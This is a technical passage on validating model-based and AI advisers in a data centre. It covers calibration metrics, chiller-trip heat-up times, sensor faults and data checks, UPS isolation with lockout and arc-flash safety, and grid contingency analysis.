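Engineers who calibrate building energy models usually report two other measures. Mean bias error shows whether the model is too high or too low overall. The coefficient of variation of the root mean square error, or CV(RMSE), shows how large the individual errors are, and gives extra weight to big ones. For n measurements m, with average m̄ and predictions p:

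$$\text{MBE}=\frac{\sum (m_i-p_i)}{n\,\bar m}\qquad \text{CV(RMSE)}=\frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{\sum (m_i-p_i)^2}{n}}$$

The 2014 edition of Guideline 14 from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, sets the usual thresholds for calibrated energy simulations. (Its formulas divide by slightly less than n, which hardly matters with thousands of readings.)

| Data used | Mean bias error | CV(RMSE) |
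|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Within ±5% | At most 15% |
| Hourly | Within ±10% | At most 30% |

A model can pass this test and still be badly wrong when accuracy matters most. Suppose a cooling plant draws 200 kW in every hour of the year except the 88 hottest, when it draws 300 kW, and the model predicts 200 kW throughout. Its mean bias error is about 0.5% and its CV(RMSE) is about 5%. It passes easily, even though its prediction is 100 kW too low in each of those 88 hours.

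A model that predicts energy use perfectly could still miss an overheated rack. If one rack takes in air 5°C too warm and another takes in air 5°C too cool, the chillers may remove the same total heat as if both were at the right temperature, so the energy meter would show no difference. To validate a model's predicted peak rack temperatures, engineers need thermometers in front of the racks, including those most likely to overheat, and must report the largest error as well as the average.

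### Forty-eight seconds or seventeen minutes

The chiller example shows how much one uncertain parameter can matter. Suppose the hall is running at an IT load of 950 kW, the most two chillers can handle, and produces 1,000 kW of heat. Chiller 3 is on standby. One of the running chillers trips, so 500 kW of heat is no longer being removed. How long does the hall take to warm by 10°C?

If only the air stores the heat, the answer is less than a minute. The hall contains 2,000 cubic metres of air, each cubic metre weighs about 1.2 kg, and it takes about 1 kJ to warm a kilogram of air by one degree:

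$$t=\frac{2{,}000\times1.2\times1.005\times10}{500}\approx 48\ \text{seconds}$$

But the hall also holds 100 racks. If each weighs 1,000 kg and needs 0.5 kJ per kilogram for each degree, the racks store about 20 times as much heat as the air:

$$t=\frac{(2{,}412+100\times1{,}000\times0.5)\times10}{500}\approx 1{,}050\ \text{seconds}\approx 17\ \text{minutes}$$

If the hall had only 48 seconds, it would overheat long before even Trane's three-minute restart was complete, but 17 minutes would leave time for the 12-minute start that Lin and colleagues assumed. A hall that starts at 20°C can warm by only 7°C before it reaches 27°C, which shortens the two estimates to 34 seconds and about 12 minutes. Both estimates leave out the chilled water, and adding the 10 cubic metres in the loop would extend the 17 minutes to about 31.

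The longer estimate assumes that the metal warms as fast as the air, but heat takes time to pass between them. If 100 kW flows into the metal for each degree that the air has warmed more than the metal, the air warms by nearly 5°C in the first minute, then by about 0.6°C a minute, and reaches 10°C after about nine and a half minutes. At 50 kW per degree, it reaches 10°C in less than two and a half minutes. Fitting a model to data from normal operation might never reveal this heat transfer rate, because the temperatures hardly change.

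A short test would show which estimate is nearer. On a cool night, staff could partly close the water valves on the cooling coils to reduce cooling by a measured 100 kW for two minutes, while fast thermometers in front of the racks record the temperature. The three assumptions predict clearly different results:

| What stores the heat | Rise after two minutes with 100 kW too little cooling |
|---|---|
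| Air only | About 5°C |
| Air and racks, with 100 kW per degree between them | About 1°C |
| Air and racks, warming together | About 0.2°C |

Staff would keep a technician at the valves and stop the test at a preset temperature. The racks must contain their servers. Engineers often test a new hall with portable heaters before the servers arrive, but the result would be closer to the air-only estimate because most of the metal is missing.

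Closing valves doesn't test the chillers, the water loop or the automatic start. Once the small test has shown how fast the hall warms, staff could trip a real chiller at a load that leaves plenty of time to respond and compare the temperatures at each rack with the model's predictions.

### Stating the valid range and adding a margin

A model's approval should count only under conditions in which someone has tested the model. For the example hall, the engineers might write down the following range:

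| Item | Tested range |
|---|---|
| IT load | 400 to 900 kW |
| Supply air | 18°C to 24°C |
| Chillers | Two or three running, or one for up to 12 minutes after a trip |
| Layout | Racks and barriers as surveyed on a stated date |
| Largest error found | At the hottest rack, separately for normal running and for trips |

Software can compare current conditions with such a list before each check. If the load is 930 kW, the model does not approve the change and chiller 3 keeps running. Jadhav and Liu similarly checked that their proposed settings lay within the middle 98% of the training data for several key quantities. But checking each quantity separately can miss an unfamiliar combination. For example, the records may include loads of 900 kW and outdoor temperatures of 35°C, but never both at once.

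*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* describes a stricter method called MOReL. MOReL ends any simulation that reaches conditions the model can't predict reliably and gives it a bad score. A controller trained this way learns to avoid those conditions instead of exploiting the model's mistakes.

Inside the tested range, the model still makes errors, so its predictions need a margin below the limit. The safety layer that left the hottest rack at exactly 27°C had none, and even a slight underprediction would have put the rack over. Shen and colleagues compared several kinds of margin in simulation, over 30 periods of 72 hours with sudden AI workloads:

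| Margin for error | Time above the hardware's critical temperature | Operating cost compared with no margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | n/a |
| Fixed, from the 99th percentile of past errors | 0.05% | 16.0% higher |
| Fixed allowance for future errors that differ from past ones | 0.10% | 6.2% higher |
| The same allowance, adjusted to the workload and the power grid | 0.07% | 2.3% higher |

The adjustable margin cut the time servers were too hot from about 2.4 hours in each 72-hour period, with no margin, to about three minutes. It is attractive because it costs so little, and it protects against uncertain workloads. But it narrows when conditions look calm, and a chiller can still trip then, so trips need a separate margin.

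The example hall's upper limit of 21°C for supply air had no such margin. It came from a calculated rise of 6°C after a trip at 800 kW, which brings the air to exactly 27°C. Suppose staff carry out several test trips, and in the worst one the hottest rack gets 1.8°C warmer than the model predicted. The supply-air limit should then be no higher than

$$27-6-1.8=19.2\,^\circ\text{C}$$

A few trips probably won't include the worst possible error, so the engineers might set the limit at 19°C and raise it only if later tests support it.

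## How faulty input data produces wrong advice

The margin that engineers add to a model's predictions covers the model's own errors, but not errors in the readings it starts from. If a thermometer in a water pipe is wrong, even a perfect model of the example hall can predict safe temperatures for a change that overheats the servers. The thermometer's error can be too small to notice on a screen.

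### How half a degree hides 100 kW

Software can calculate the hall's heat load as a technician would, from the flow and temperature rise of the chilled water:

$$Q=\dot m\,c\,(T_{\text{return}}-T_{\text{supply}})$$

Here ṁ is the water flow, c is the specific heat of water (4.19 kJ per kilogram per degree), and the two temperatures are those of the water returning from the hall and the water supplied to it. If 47.7 kg flows each second and warms by 5°C, the heat load is 47.7 × 4.19 × 5, or about 1,000 kW, which is the combined capacity of two 500 kW chillers.

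Suppose the return thermometer reads 0.5°C too low. The temperature difference appears to be 4.5°C and the load 900 kW, so the two chillers seem to have 100 kW to spare. If a customer starts a job that adds 80 kW of heat, the calculated load rises to 980 kW, which still looks safe. In fact the chillers are 80 kW short, and the 10 cubic metres of water in the loop warm by about 7°C an hour.

Two thermometers that are each only 0.25°C out, in opposite directions, produce the same result. Wang, Sun and colleagues, in *A Control Scheme of Enhanced Reliability for Multiple Chiller Plants*, point out that errors in these thermometers matter so much because the temperature difference is generally small. If the plant halves the flow, the water warms by twice as much and the same error matters half as much:

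| Water flow | True difference | Measured difference | True load | Calculated load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.7 kg/s | 5°C | 4.5°C | 1,000 kW | 900 kW |
| 23.9 kg/s | 10°C | 9.5°C | 1,000 kW | 950 kW |

In a plant with constant-speed pumps, the temperature difference also shrinks as the load falls. At a flow of 47.7 kg/s and a load of 500 kW, the water warms by only 2.5°C, and the thermometer's error lowers the calculated load by a fifth.

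### Faults that a range check misses

A range check rejects readings outside set limits, such as chilled water below 3°C or above 25°C. It is cheap and catches broken wires, but most of the faults that could mislead an adviser produce believable numbers:

| Fault | What the adviser sees | Does a range check detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A temperature that is always 0.5°C too low | No |
| Drift | An error that grows over months | Only once it is very large |
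| Noise | Readings that jump around the true value | Only the largest jumps |
| Stuck value | A normal temperature that never changes | No |
| Missing value | A gap, a zero, or the last good value repeated | Yes for a gap or zero, no for a repeated value |
| Stale reading | A temperature that was correct ten minutes ago | No |
| Unsynchronised clocks | Events in the wrong order | No |
| Wrong units | A number that is wrong by a constant factor | Only if the factor is large |
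| Mislabelled point | Chiller 2's readings under chiller 3's name | No |
| Outdated drawing or asset record | Equipment or connections that have since changed | No |
| Deliberate manipulation | Whatever the attacker chooses | Not if the values stay within the limits |

A stuck value can do more harm than a small bias. If the return temperature reading sticks when the load is 800 kW, and the flow and supply temperature stay the same, the calculated load will remain at 800 kW while the real load climbs to 1 MW.

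Clock errors mainly confuse diagnosis. Suppose chiller 1 trips at 2:00 and the water starts to warm at 2:01, but the alarm system logs the trip at 2:05 because its clock is five minutes fast. An adviser that compares the alarm and temperature logs could conclude that warm water caused the trip.

Mixed units are a particular risk at older sites because much of the older equipment lacks standard data formats, as CISA notes. If software read a flow of 756 US gallons a minute as 756 litres a second, a range check would catch the error. But a range check could miss the smaller error that occurs when a meter reports imperial gallons and the software assumes US gallons. The flow then appears 17% too low, and a load of 1,000 kW looks like 833 kW.

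*"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, lists incorrect metadata and ageing data among the problems that affect AI. Metadata includes the labels that identify each reading. In the example hall, the drawings may still show chiller 3's pump on its own electrical supply after an electrician has moved it to the board that feeds chiller 1. A fault on that board would then stop chiller 1 and prevent chiller 3 from starting in its place. The adviser would overstate the spare capacity even if every sensor were accurate.

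*Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (2023) observes that attackers must keep false readings within a reasonable range to avoid easy detection. *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems* (2022) describes how a false room temperature can waste energy by triggering needless cooling. In the example hall, a false return-water temperature that was slightly too low would be more dangerous, because it could lead staff to switch off a chiller they needed.

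### Operators' confidence in their data

The 2026 Uptime survey was the first in its series to ask about data quality. Donnellan and colleagues report these answers from 610 operators:

| Quality of operational data | Very confident | Mostly confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45% | 48% | 93% |
| Timeliness | 43% | 50% | 93% |
| Use for operational decisions | 39% | 50% | 89% |
| Completeness | 35% | 51% | 86% |

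Reported confidence in data averages just over 90%. Yet the same survey report says that many operators admit in private that they don't trust their data, because of unreliable old systems, data held in silos and systems that don't work together. Donnellan and colleagues consider high confidence valuable only when governance, validation and maintenance support it.

The public and private answers could both be honest. An operator with 2,000 sensors, 99% of them accurate, has good reason to feel mostly confident, but 20 sensors are still inaccurate, and one of those may be the return thermometer. Operators may also trust a reading because it has never caused trouble, but a thermometer that is 0.5°C out may cause none until the plant needs its last 100 kW of cooling.

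Measuring a sensor's accuracy requires comparing it with a better instrument or an independent one. Wang, Sun and colleagues cite a 2001 study that, unlike the survey, did this, at a number of normally maintained chiller plants in Hong Kong. Researchers added a second set of thermometers to each plant, and in a large proportion of the plants the two sets gave cooling loads more than 30% apart. When the true temperature difference is 5°C, a 30% gap is a disagreement of about 1.5°C, three times the error in the example. The study is old and its plants served ordinary buildings, so it can't show how accurate data centre sensors are today.

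### Experiments with deliberate sensor faults

Wang, Sun and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in a 2008 simulation of the six-chiller plant at a Hong Kong skyscraper. Each chiller could remove 7,230 kW of heat and, at full load, cooled its water by 5°C, as in the example hall. They altered the water temperature data with random noise, occasional jumps of 1°C, and a 0.9°C bias that lasted four hours at a time. The largest error in the calculated load was close to 20,000 kW, nearly the capacity of three chillers.

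In a simulated week, a conventional controller that used the faulty load directly switched chillers on or off 70 times, compared with 36 times for a controller that used a corrected load. The conventional controller also let the temperature stay 0.4°C above target for 41.2 hours, compared with 5.9 hours for the other. (The paper describes this as the building's temperature in one place and the chilled water's in another.) Correcting the load improved cooling and reduced energy use by about 1.4%.

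Sun (2023), in *Measurement Uncertainty Quantification and Probability-based Control*, collects results from other studies of building cooling:

| Fault | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Supply-air thermometer reads 2°C too high | Air-handling unit uses 38% more energy |
| Errors in outdoor airflow control | 17% more energy for cooling, 43% more for heating |
| Low or high level of error in the data for chiller control | Under-cooling increases by 20% or 57.1% |
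| Errors in the data for a fault-diagnosis model | Diagnosis accuracy falls from 82.4% to 61.5% |

In another study that Sun cites, measurement errors reduced chiller switching by 6% to 32%, but the supply air strayed from its target by at least 51% more than before. An operator who judged the plant by how often its chillers started would have thought its performance had improved.

The direction of the error also matters, because the plant runs a chiller it doesn't need if the calculated load is too high, and may not have enough cooling if it is too low. *In situ performance comparison and evaluation* (2013) also found that the two kinds of error affect chiller control differently. Data centre engineers should therefore report overestimates and underestimates separately, because averaging them together would hide dangerous underestimates.

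*Uncertainty analysis for chiller sequencing control* examines four common methods of choosing which chillers to run, based on total load, return-water temperature, bypass flow or the chillers' electrical power. Errors in any of these indicators can make the control work incorrectly, so switching to a different one doesn't avoid the problem.

The best evidence that sensor faults may be harmless comes from ventilation. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, simulated 20 zones for 30 days and compared two controllers. One increased ventilation when its sensor showed 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the other used the true level. Their decisions differed 2.59% of the time with ordinary drift, noise and a few missing readings, and 7.00% of the time with eight times as much drift. Yet under ordinary conditions, carbon dioxide was above the threshold 41.3% of the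 time with either controller. Needless and missed increases in ventilation roughly cancelled out, and the carbon dioxide level changed too slowly for a brief mistake to matter.

This is a useful warning against assuming that every wrong reading causes harm, but the building was imaginary and its sensors drifted randomly up and down. Saad Saoud did not test a constant bias and says it may do more damage. Mistakes in advice about spare capacity also don't cancel out. If staff wrongly isolate chiller 3 on Monday and another chiller trips that night, running chiller 3 needlessly on Tuesday won't help.

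### Rare failures and changed equipment

Even when its sensors are accurate, a plant's records contain few failures. Markussen and colleagues note that faults and accidents are often what the AI is meant to predict or detect. If the example hall has two chiller trips in a year, each lasting 20 minutes, only eight of its 105,120 five-minute records show a trip. Software that always reported normal operation would be right more than 99.99% of the time but would miss both trips.

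The adviser may also give no warning that it lacks relevant data. According to Markussen and colleagues, a situation new to an algorithm will not necessarily trigger an alarm. Engineers can fill gaps in the data with records from deliberate tests or simulated failures. Markussen and colleagues think well-designed synthetic data can help, but warn that repeatedly training AI on data generated by other AI can make the trained AI's results useless.

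Using the adviser can widen the gap. If staff follow its advice and leave chiller 3 on standby for most of the year, next year's training data will contain very little about how chiller 3 performs under load. Markussen and colleagues call this kind of problem feedback loop bias.

Old records can also mislead when the equipment changes. Suppose an adviser estimates a chiller's cooling load from its electricity use, based on records showing that 1 kW of electricity removes 5 kW of heat. Technicians then fit a better compressor that removes 6 kW. At a cooling load of 450 kW, the chiller now draws 75 kW instead of 90, and the adviser estimates the load at 375 kW. The power meter is right, but the estimate is 17% too low. After replacing a major part, staff should suspend the affected advice until someone has checked the model against new measurements. Slower changes, such as fouling in a heat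 exchanger, need regular monitoring after launch.

### Checks before the data reaches the adviser

Calibration is the most direct check. Sun reports that ASHRAE recommends calibrating cooling-system instruments every year, but that site conditions and costs make this difficult, and many sensors are never calibrated. For the heat-load calculation, a technician should put the supply and return thermometers in the same water bath, where their readings should match. If the readings differ by 0.5°C, the calculated load is wrong even if each thermometer is within its tolerance. The calibration record should include the error before any adjustment, because that error is also in the data used to train the adviser.

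Redundant sensors reveal problems between calibrations. If two thermometers disagree, a third usually shows which one is wrong. But three thermometers from the same batch may drift together, and if all three share one converter, their readings can freeze at the same time.

An energy balance checks measurements of different kinds against each other. At an IT load of 950 kW, the hall's electrical equipment produces 1,000 kW of heat. If the chilled water appears to carry away only 900 kW, some measurement is wrong. Sun gives typical accuracies of 1% for power meters and 2% for flow meters, which together could explain about 30 kW of the 100 kW gap. Thermometer error probably explains the rest.

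A third measurement can show which of two conflicting readings is right. The cooling-tower water carries away the heat from the hall plus the electricity that the chillers use. If the chillers draw 200 kW and the tower water carries 1,200 kW, the hall must be producing 1,000 kW, so the electrical figure is right. A mass balance provides a similar check, because the flow in the main pipe should equal the total flow through the individual chillers. *Online sensor fault diagnosis for robust chiller sequencing control* uses such redundant information to identify whether the flow meter or the supply thermometer is faulty.

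Heat balances need steady conditions, because water and racks store heat while the load is changing. They also need independent meters. Markussen and colleagues warn that poor data can mislead both the software and the operator who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

To avoid using stale data, the adviser can reject any reading older than a set limit, such as two minutes. It should calculate age from the time of measurement, because some systems put a new timestamp on an old value when they pass it on. All clocks should follow the same time source. A separate rule can flag a temperature that hasn't changed for an hour. A steady reading is not always a fault, though, because some data historians store a new value only when it differs noticeably from the last one.

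Finding mislabelled points requires a physical test. In point-to-point verification, a technician at the pipe warms one thermometer by a known amount while a colleague watches the adviser's screen. They record which reading changes, by how much and how quickly, so one test checks the label, the units and the delay. If each point takes five minutes, two people can check 300 points in 25 hours. Staff check the drawings on a separate visit by tracing the pipes and cables that the spare chiller depends on.

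### Can machine learning repair bad data?

Much of this work would be unnecessary if software could correct faulty readings by itself. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) criticises earlier methods for relying on restrictive assumptions, such as a fixed bias or a fault in only one zone at a time. It proposes a learned controller that, according to the paper, can handle a broader range of faults.

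There is good evidence that some corrections work. In their Hong Kong simulation, Wang, Sun and colleagues combined two estimates of the cooling load, one from water readings and one from the chillers' electrical power. Random noise in the water readings averages out over time, so they measure the overall level well. The electrical estimate may be consistently too high or too low, but it follows changes well. When the software detected a sudden jump in the water readings, it took the last good load and added the change in the electrical estimate. This kept 95% of errors within 1,200 kW, or about a sixth of one chiller's capacity.

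The method was weakest just after a chiller started, when electrical power is a poor guide to cooling. During that period the software reverted to the uncorrected water readings. In a data centre, staff would most need an accurate load figure then, to find out whether the spare chiller was taking over.

Sun tested a correction based on energy and mass balances. The software begins with a plausible range for each flow meter's error, then searches for the combination of errors that best reconciles all the measurements. In the most difficult simulated case, the main chilled-water meter read 8.50 litres a second too low, an error of roughly 10%. The software estimated the error at 6.44 litres a second, and correcting for that would reduce the error to about 2.4%. However, the true error was outside the software's 99% range of 4.80 to 8.16 litres a second.

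*An online robust sequencing control strategy*, by Sun and two colleagues, found in control tests that such corrections reduced the error in the cooling load by about 79% and unmet cooling by up to 31%. The remaining shortfall would matter much more in a data centre than in an office.

Sun's method also assumes that the thermometers and power meters are accurate. In the example hall, a thermometer is faulty, so the water appears to carry only 900 kW of the 1,000 kW that the electrical equipment produces. Software that assumes the thermometers are accurate will close this gap by raising the flow reading from 47.7 to 53 kg/s. The calculated load is then correct, but a technician may repair a flow meter that works. If the pumps later slow down until the water warms by 10°C, the same percentage correction to the flow will make a load of 1,000 kW look like 1,055 kW.

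Simple data cleaning can also do harm. When Saad Saoud replaced each reading with the median of the last three, the share of decisions that differed from the ideal controller's rose from 2.59% to 6.31%, because the filter reacted late. If a thermometer was biased throughout the training period, a learned model may treat the bias as normal.

Machine learning can repair a reading only if the other data contains enough reliable information about the true value. A repaired value is good enough to help staff find a fault, or to keep routine cooling going until they fix it. It should be labelled as an estimate, and staff shouldn't use it as the only evidence for switching off a spare chiller.

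### When the adviser should withhold advice

When an input fails its checks, it is safer for the adviser to withhold any advice that depends on it. The screen should show which input failed and remove the old recommendation so that nobody acts on it later.

The software from Wang, Sun and colleagues calculates a confidence score that drops towards zero when it detects a jump or a bias in the measurements, and they propose warning staff if the score stays low. But when the score is low, their controller assumes that each chiller can remove 2% more heat than its rating, to save energy by running as few chillers as possible. They recognise that this could leave too little cooling, so a separate rule starts another chiller if the water stays too warm. *Chiller sequencing control with enhanced robustness for energy efficient operation* also adjusts the assumed capacity to the quality of the measurement.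 A data centre should adjust it the other way, assuming less capacity when the data is doubtful.

Strict checks will sometimes reject good data. If the advice depends on 12 inputs and each fails its checks 1% of the time, independently of the others, the adviser will give no advice about 11% of the time. The operator can reduce this by repairing unreliable sensors or by dropping advice that depends on too many of them. Loosening the limits until the checks stop rejecting data would let faulty data through.

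Withholding new advice may not be enough if staff have already acted on earlier advice. Suppose staff put chiller 3 on standby at midnight on the AI's recommendation, and at 3 am the energy balance shows that the return thermometer has been reading low. The recommendation probably relied on that thermometer, so staff should restart chiller 3 before investigating the thermometer.

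## Does evidence from cooling carry over to electrical work?

Staff can correct the mistake with chiller 3 because the hall takes about six minutes to overheat after a chiller trip at a setpoint of 24°C. An electrical mistake may leave no time for correction, because server power supplies typically keep running for only about 20 milliseconds after their input stops.

| | Changing a cooling setpoint | Switching a circuit |
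|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | Minutes in the example hall | Milliseconds |
| Reversibility | The air cools again after staff restore the old setpoint | Power returns when staff reclose the breaker, but the servers have already crashed |
| Harm to people | Usually none | Shock, burns or death |
| Safe fallback | Full cooling | None that suits every case |

Full cooling wastes energy but is almost always safe, so a cooling controller can fall back to it when the AI fails. Electrical work has no equivalent fallback, because switching a circuit off protects the technician working on it but puts the servers at risk.

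The cooling trials provide very little evidence about switching, because they measured energy and temperatures, and nobody in them opened a breaker on the AI's advice. An operator can still use their methods, such as running an electrical adviser in shadow mode or seeding its advice with errors. Some electrical advice also leaves as much time for checks as cooling advice does. If a model predicts that a UPS battery will fail within a month, a technician can test the battery before anyone changes anything.

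### What operators blame for their outages

In the 2026 Uptime survey, 56% of 85 respondents named power as the primary cause of their most recent impactful outage. No other category, including cooling, exceeded 13%. With so few respondents, the true figure for power could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 67%. The survey figure was 45% in 2025, but Donnellan and colleagues think the rise may only be a return to the usual level. They also warn that outages often have several causes, which are hard to separate.

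Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, asked a different group about the root causes of power-related IT outages. Each of the 129 respondents could choose up to three:

| Cause | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| UPS failure | 39% |
| Transfer switch failure | 34% |
| Generator failure | 28% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the order of the first two is uncertain. The figures also don't show how many of these failures happened while someone was switching equipment, or whether better advice would have prevented them.

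More relevant here, 59% of 199 respondents in the same analysis said that staff failing to follow procedures was one of the most common ways human error had contributed to outages. Even a perfect switching procedure drafted by an AI adviser won't help if the technician doesn't follow it.

### Taking a UPS out of service

Suppose the example hall has two UPS units, A and B, each able to supply 900 kW. Every rack has two power cords, one from each unit, and at the full IT load of 1 MW each UPS normally carries 500 kW. Engineers call two complete sets of equipment 2N. In power equipment, 44% of operators told Donnellan and colleagues that this was their most common arrangement. The hall had 2N power when the servers drew 800 kW, but it no longer does at 1 MW because neither UPS can carry the whole load.

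UPS A needs a repair, and the AI adviser drafts a procedure for isolating it. Manufacturers' instructions differ, but a typical sequence is:

1. Confirm that UPS B can carry the whole load.
2. Put UPS A on static bypass, an electronic switch that passes utility power straight through the unit.
3. Close the maintenance bypass breaker, which gives the power a second route around UPS A.
4. Open UPS A's output breaker.
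5. Open its input breaker.
6. Open its battery breaker.

If the technician does step 4 before step 3, path A loses power at once. Racks with two working cords switch to UPS B, but any device whose only cord is on path A goes off. Doing step 3 before step 2 connects the utility to a UPS that is still generating its own alternating current. If the two supplies are out of sync, a large current can flow between them and damage the UPS.

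Even a correct sequence leaves path A on unprotected utility power during the repair. If the utility fails, the whole 1,000 kW load moves to UPS B, putting it at 111% of capacity. Many units tolerate such an overload for several minutes, so the hall probably keeps power if the generator starts promptly. If the generator is slow, UPS B may shut down and every server loses power. Before the failure, the screen would show both units at 56% of capacity, and nothing would look wrong. If the adviser's meter reads 20% low, the adviser would see a load of 800 kW and pass step 1.

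The adviser needs at least five kinds of information for this job, and a qualified person has to confirm each of them at the equipment:

| Information | Where the adviser gets it | What the qualified person confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker positions | Contacts that report "open" or "closed" | The mechanical indicator on each breaker |
| Interlocks, which block unsafe combinations of switches | Drawings and control logic | The keys and locks are in place, and nobody has defeated them |
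| Load on the remaining path | Power meters | The current in each phase at UPS B |
| Protection settings | The site's last electrical study | The settings on the breakers themselves |
| Stored energy | Equipment manuals | The battery breaker is open and the capacitors have discharged |

Protection settings determine how much current a breaker allows, and for how long. Suppose the load is really 880 kW, which UPS B can carry. In a 400 V three-phase supply, and treating all the current as useful power, that load draws

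$$I=\frac{P}{\sqrt3\,V}=\frac{880{,}000}{1.732\times400}\approx1{,}270\ \text{A}$$

If UPS B's output breaker is set to trip at 1,000 A, it will open some time after the load moves to UPS B. An adviser given the UPS's capacity but not the breaker's setting would not predict this.

### Arc flash, lockout and proof that a circuit is dead

An arc flash happens when current jumps through the air between conductors, for example because a tool slips or a breaker fails as it closes. The arc can burn someone who never touched a live part. Engineers measure the heat that reaches a worker in calories per square centimetre, and about 1.2 is enough to cause a second-degree burn on bare skin.

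The heat grows roughly in proportion to how long the arc lasts. If a breaker that opens in 0.1 seconds limits it to 4 calories per square centimetre, one that takes 0.5 seconds allows about 20. Clothing that protects against 8 would be adequate in the first case but not the second. So an adviser that recommends a longer delay to stop a breaker tripping needlessly may improve uptime but make the next repair more dangerous.

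The usual way to avoid both shock and arc flash is to switch the equipment off and keep it off. Lockout means putting a padlock on each switch that could restore power, and OSHA's *Lockout-Tagout Interactive Training Program* describes its purpose as preventing injuries from unexpected start-up or stored energy. OSHA is the US workplace safety regulator. FindLaw reproduces its rule for electrical work, as of January 2025. For UPS A, the rule amounts to this:

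- Disconnect every source of electricity, including the battery. A push button, selector switch or interlock is not enough by itself.
- Discharge the capacitors if their energy could hurt someone.
- Put a lock and a tag on each disconnecting switch (the rule allows a few exceptions).
- Have a qualified person check that nobody can restart the equipment.
- Have a qualified person test the parts that workers could touch, including for backfeed, which is power arriving from an unexpected direction.

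Workers must treat a disconnected part as live until the lock or tag is on. This applies to a technician about to open a UPS cabinet even if an AI adviser has reported the UPS as "isolated". On circuits above 600 volts, the technician must also check the voltage tester immediately before and after the test, because a broken tester can show zero volts on a live cable.

Testing a circuit for absence of voltage is itself hazardous, and Electrical Contractor's *Is a second person needed?* stresses that it counts as energised work because nobody yet knows that the circuit is dead. A reading of zero volts may not prove that it is. *2027 NFPA 70E Update* (Phillips, 2026) previews the next edition of the main US standard for electrical safety at work, including a new requirement for further tests where a voltage test can't prove that a circuit is dead. It gives the example of current transformers,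 whose output can have very little voltage but a hazardous current. NFPA (2026), the standard's publisher, says the new edition also requires a second person when someone is at risk from justified work on live equipment.

### Who counts as qualified

Under the US definition, given in the North Carolina Department of Labor's *Subpart S*, a qualified person has received training in the construction, operation and hazards of electrical equipment and has demonstrated the relevant skills and knowledge. Attending a course meets only the training requirement.

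Qualification also depends on the equipment. J. J. Keller's *Key definitions for general industry and construction* notes that a person is likely to be qualified on some of a workplace's equipment and unqualified on the rest. Phillips reports that the 2027 standard applies the same idea to tasks. A technician with the expertise to judge the advice to stop chiller 3 may not be qualified to approve the procedure for UPS A.

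British law has a similar effect without listing qualified people. Under the Electricity at Work Regulations 1989, anyone doing work that requires technical knowledge or experience to prevent danger must have that knowledge or experience, or work under suitable supervision.

These rules mostly concern the person at the equipment. OSHA's *Training* covers employees who face a risk of shock that the installation hasn't reduced to a safe level. A manager who approves the adviser's procedure from an office faces no such risk, but a mistake in the procedure could kill someone else. An operator should therefore require the approver, as well as the worker, to be qualified on the UPS.

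### Is electrical advice easier to check?

There is a good argument that electrical advice is easier to verify than cooling advice. Nobody can list all the ways air might move through a hall, but a breaker is meant to be either open or closed. Steps 2 to 6 of the UPS procedure can occur in only 120 orders, and software can check every one.

Two rules eliminate all but eight of the 120 possible orders of the steps. UPS A must be on static bypass before anyone closes the maintenance bypass or opens the battery breaker, and the maintenance bypass must be closed before anyone opens the input or output breaker. Checking a procedure against these rules takes a fraction of a second, gives the same answer every time, and works equally well whether an engineer, an optimiser or a language model wrote it.

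*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) proposes something similar for power grids. Some grid companies already simulate a switching programme before carrying it out. The proposed tool would also simulate all the programmes planned for a period together, in the expected order and in other orders, to find conflicts between them.

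But a procedure can obey both rules and still endanger workers. If the adviser leaves out step 4, the racks have power throughout, but the output breaker is closed, so electricity from the maintenance bypass can flow backwards into UPS A while someone is repairing it. A third rule would catch this by rejecting any plan that leaves a route from a live source to the place where people will work.

A rule check also relies on the drawing and the reported positions. If one of a breaker's three contacts has welded shut, the breaker may show as open while one phase is still live. An outdated drawing can leave out a live route. So a rule check can give stronger evidence about an electrical plan than a model can about the air in a hall, but only a test at the equipment can show that the plant matches the plan. Operators can safely let the software reject a procedure automatically, but the software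 should never clear anyone to touch a conductor.

### How grid operators check a proposed action

For decades, grid control rooms have used calculations to check switching, and they are now adding machine learning. Forecasting is the use that most resembles cooling. If demand is 70,000 MW and the forecast was 2% too low, operators have to find another 1,400 MW, which they can normally get from reserve generation. The tools ERCOT listed as already in use in 2025 predict the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and detect unusual market prices, but none recommends opening a breaker.

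Contingency analysis is closer to the UPS problem. It estimates what would happen if a line or generator failed, using a picture of the grid that other software assembles from meter readings. In examples from Cassiadoro and colleagues, the most serious limits require immediate action, while severe frequency deviations allow five minutes for a response and some voltage limits allow thirty.

The underlying calculation is called power flow. It finds how electricity divides among the available lines, given the generation and demand at each point. In its simplest form, the power on a line between points 1 and 2 is

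$$P_{12}=\frac{\theta_1-\theta_2}{x_{12}}$$

where θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each end (how far its wave is ahead or behind) and x is the line's reactance, which opposes alternating current. All quantities are in scaled units. If two lines join the same points, the one with half the reactance carries twice the power.

Suppose three lines carry 300 MW into a city, and each can carry up to 220 MW. Lines A and B have the same reactance, and line C has twice as much. An adviser recommends opening line A for maintenance:

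| Situation | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 120 MW | 120 MW | 60 MW |
| Line A open | 0 | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| Line A open, then line B fails | 0 | 0 | 300 MW |

In the second row, both remaining lines are below their limits. The third row shows that if line B fails, line C carries 36% more than its limit, so operators should refuse the advice as it stands. They could make the maintenance safe by first starting generators inside the city, so that the lines have to bring in no more than 220 MW.

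The simple equation assumes normal voltages everywhere and ignores losses. The full version calculates both, but only for the grid after it has settled. Operators need separate stability software to model the swings in the first seconds after a switch opens. The full version also can't show whether the breaker will physically open or whether a crew is working on the line.

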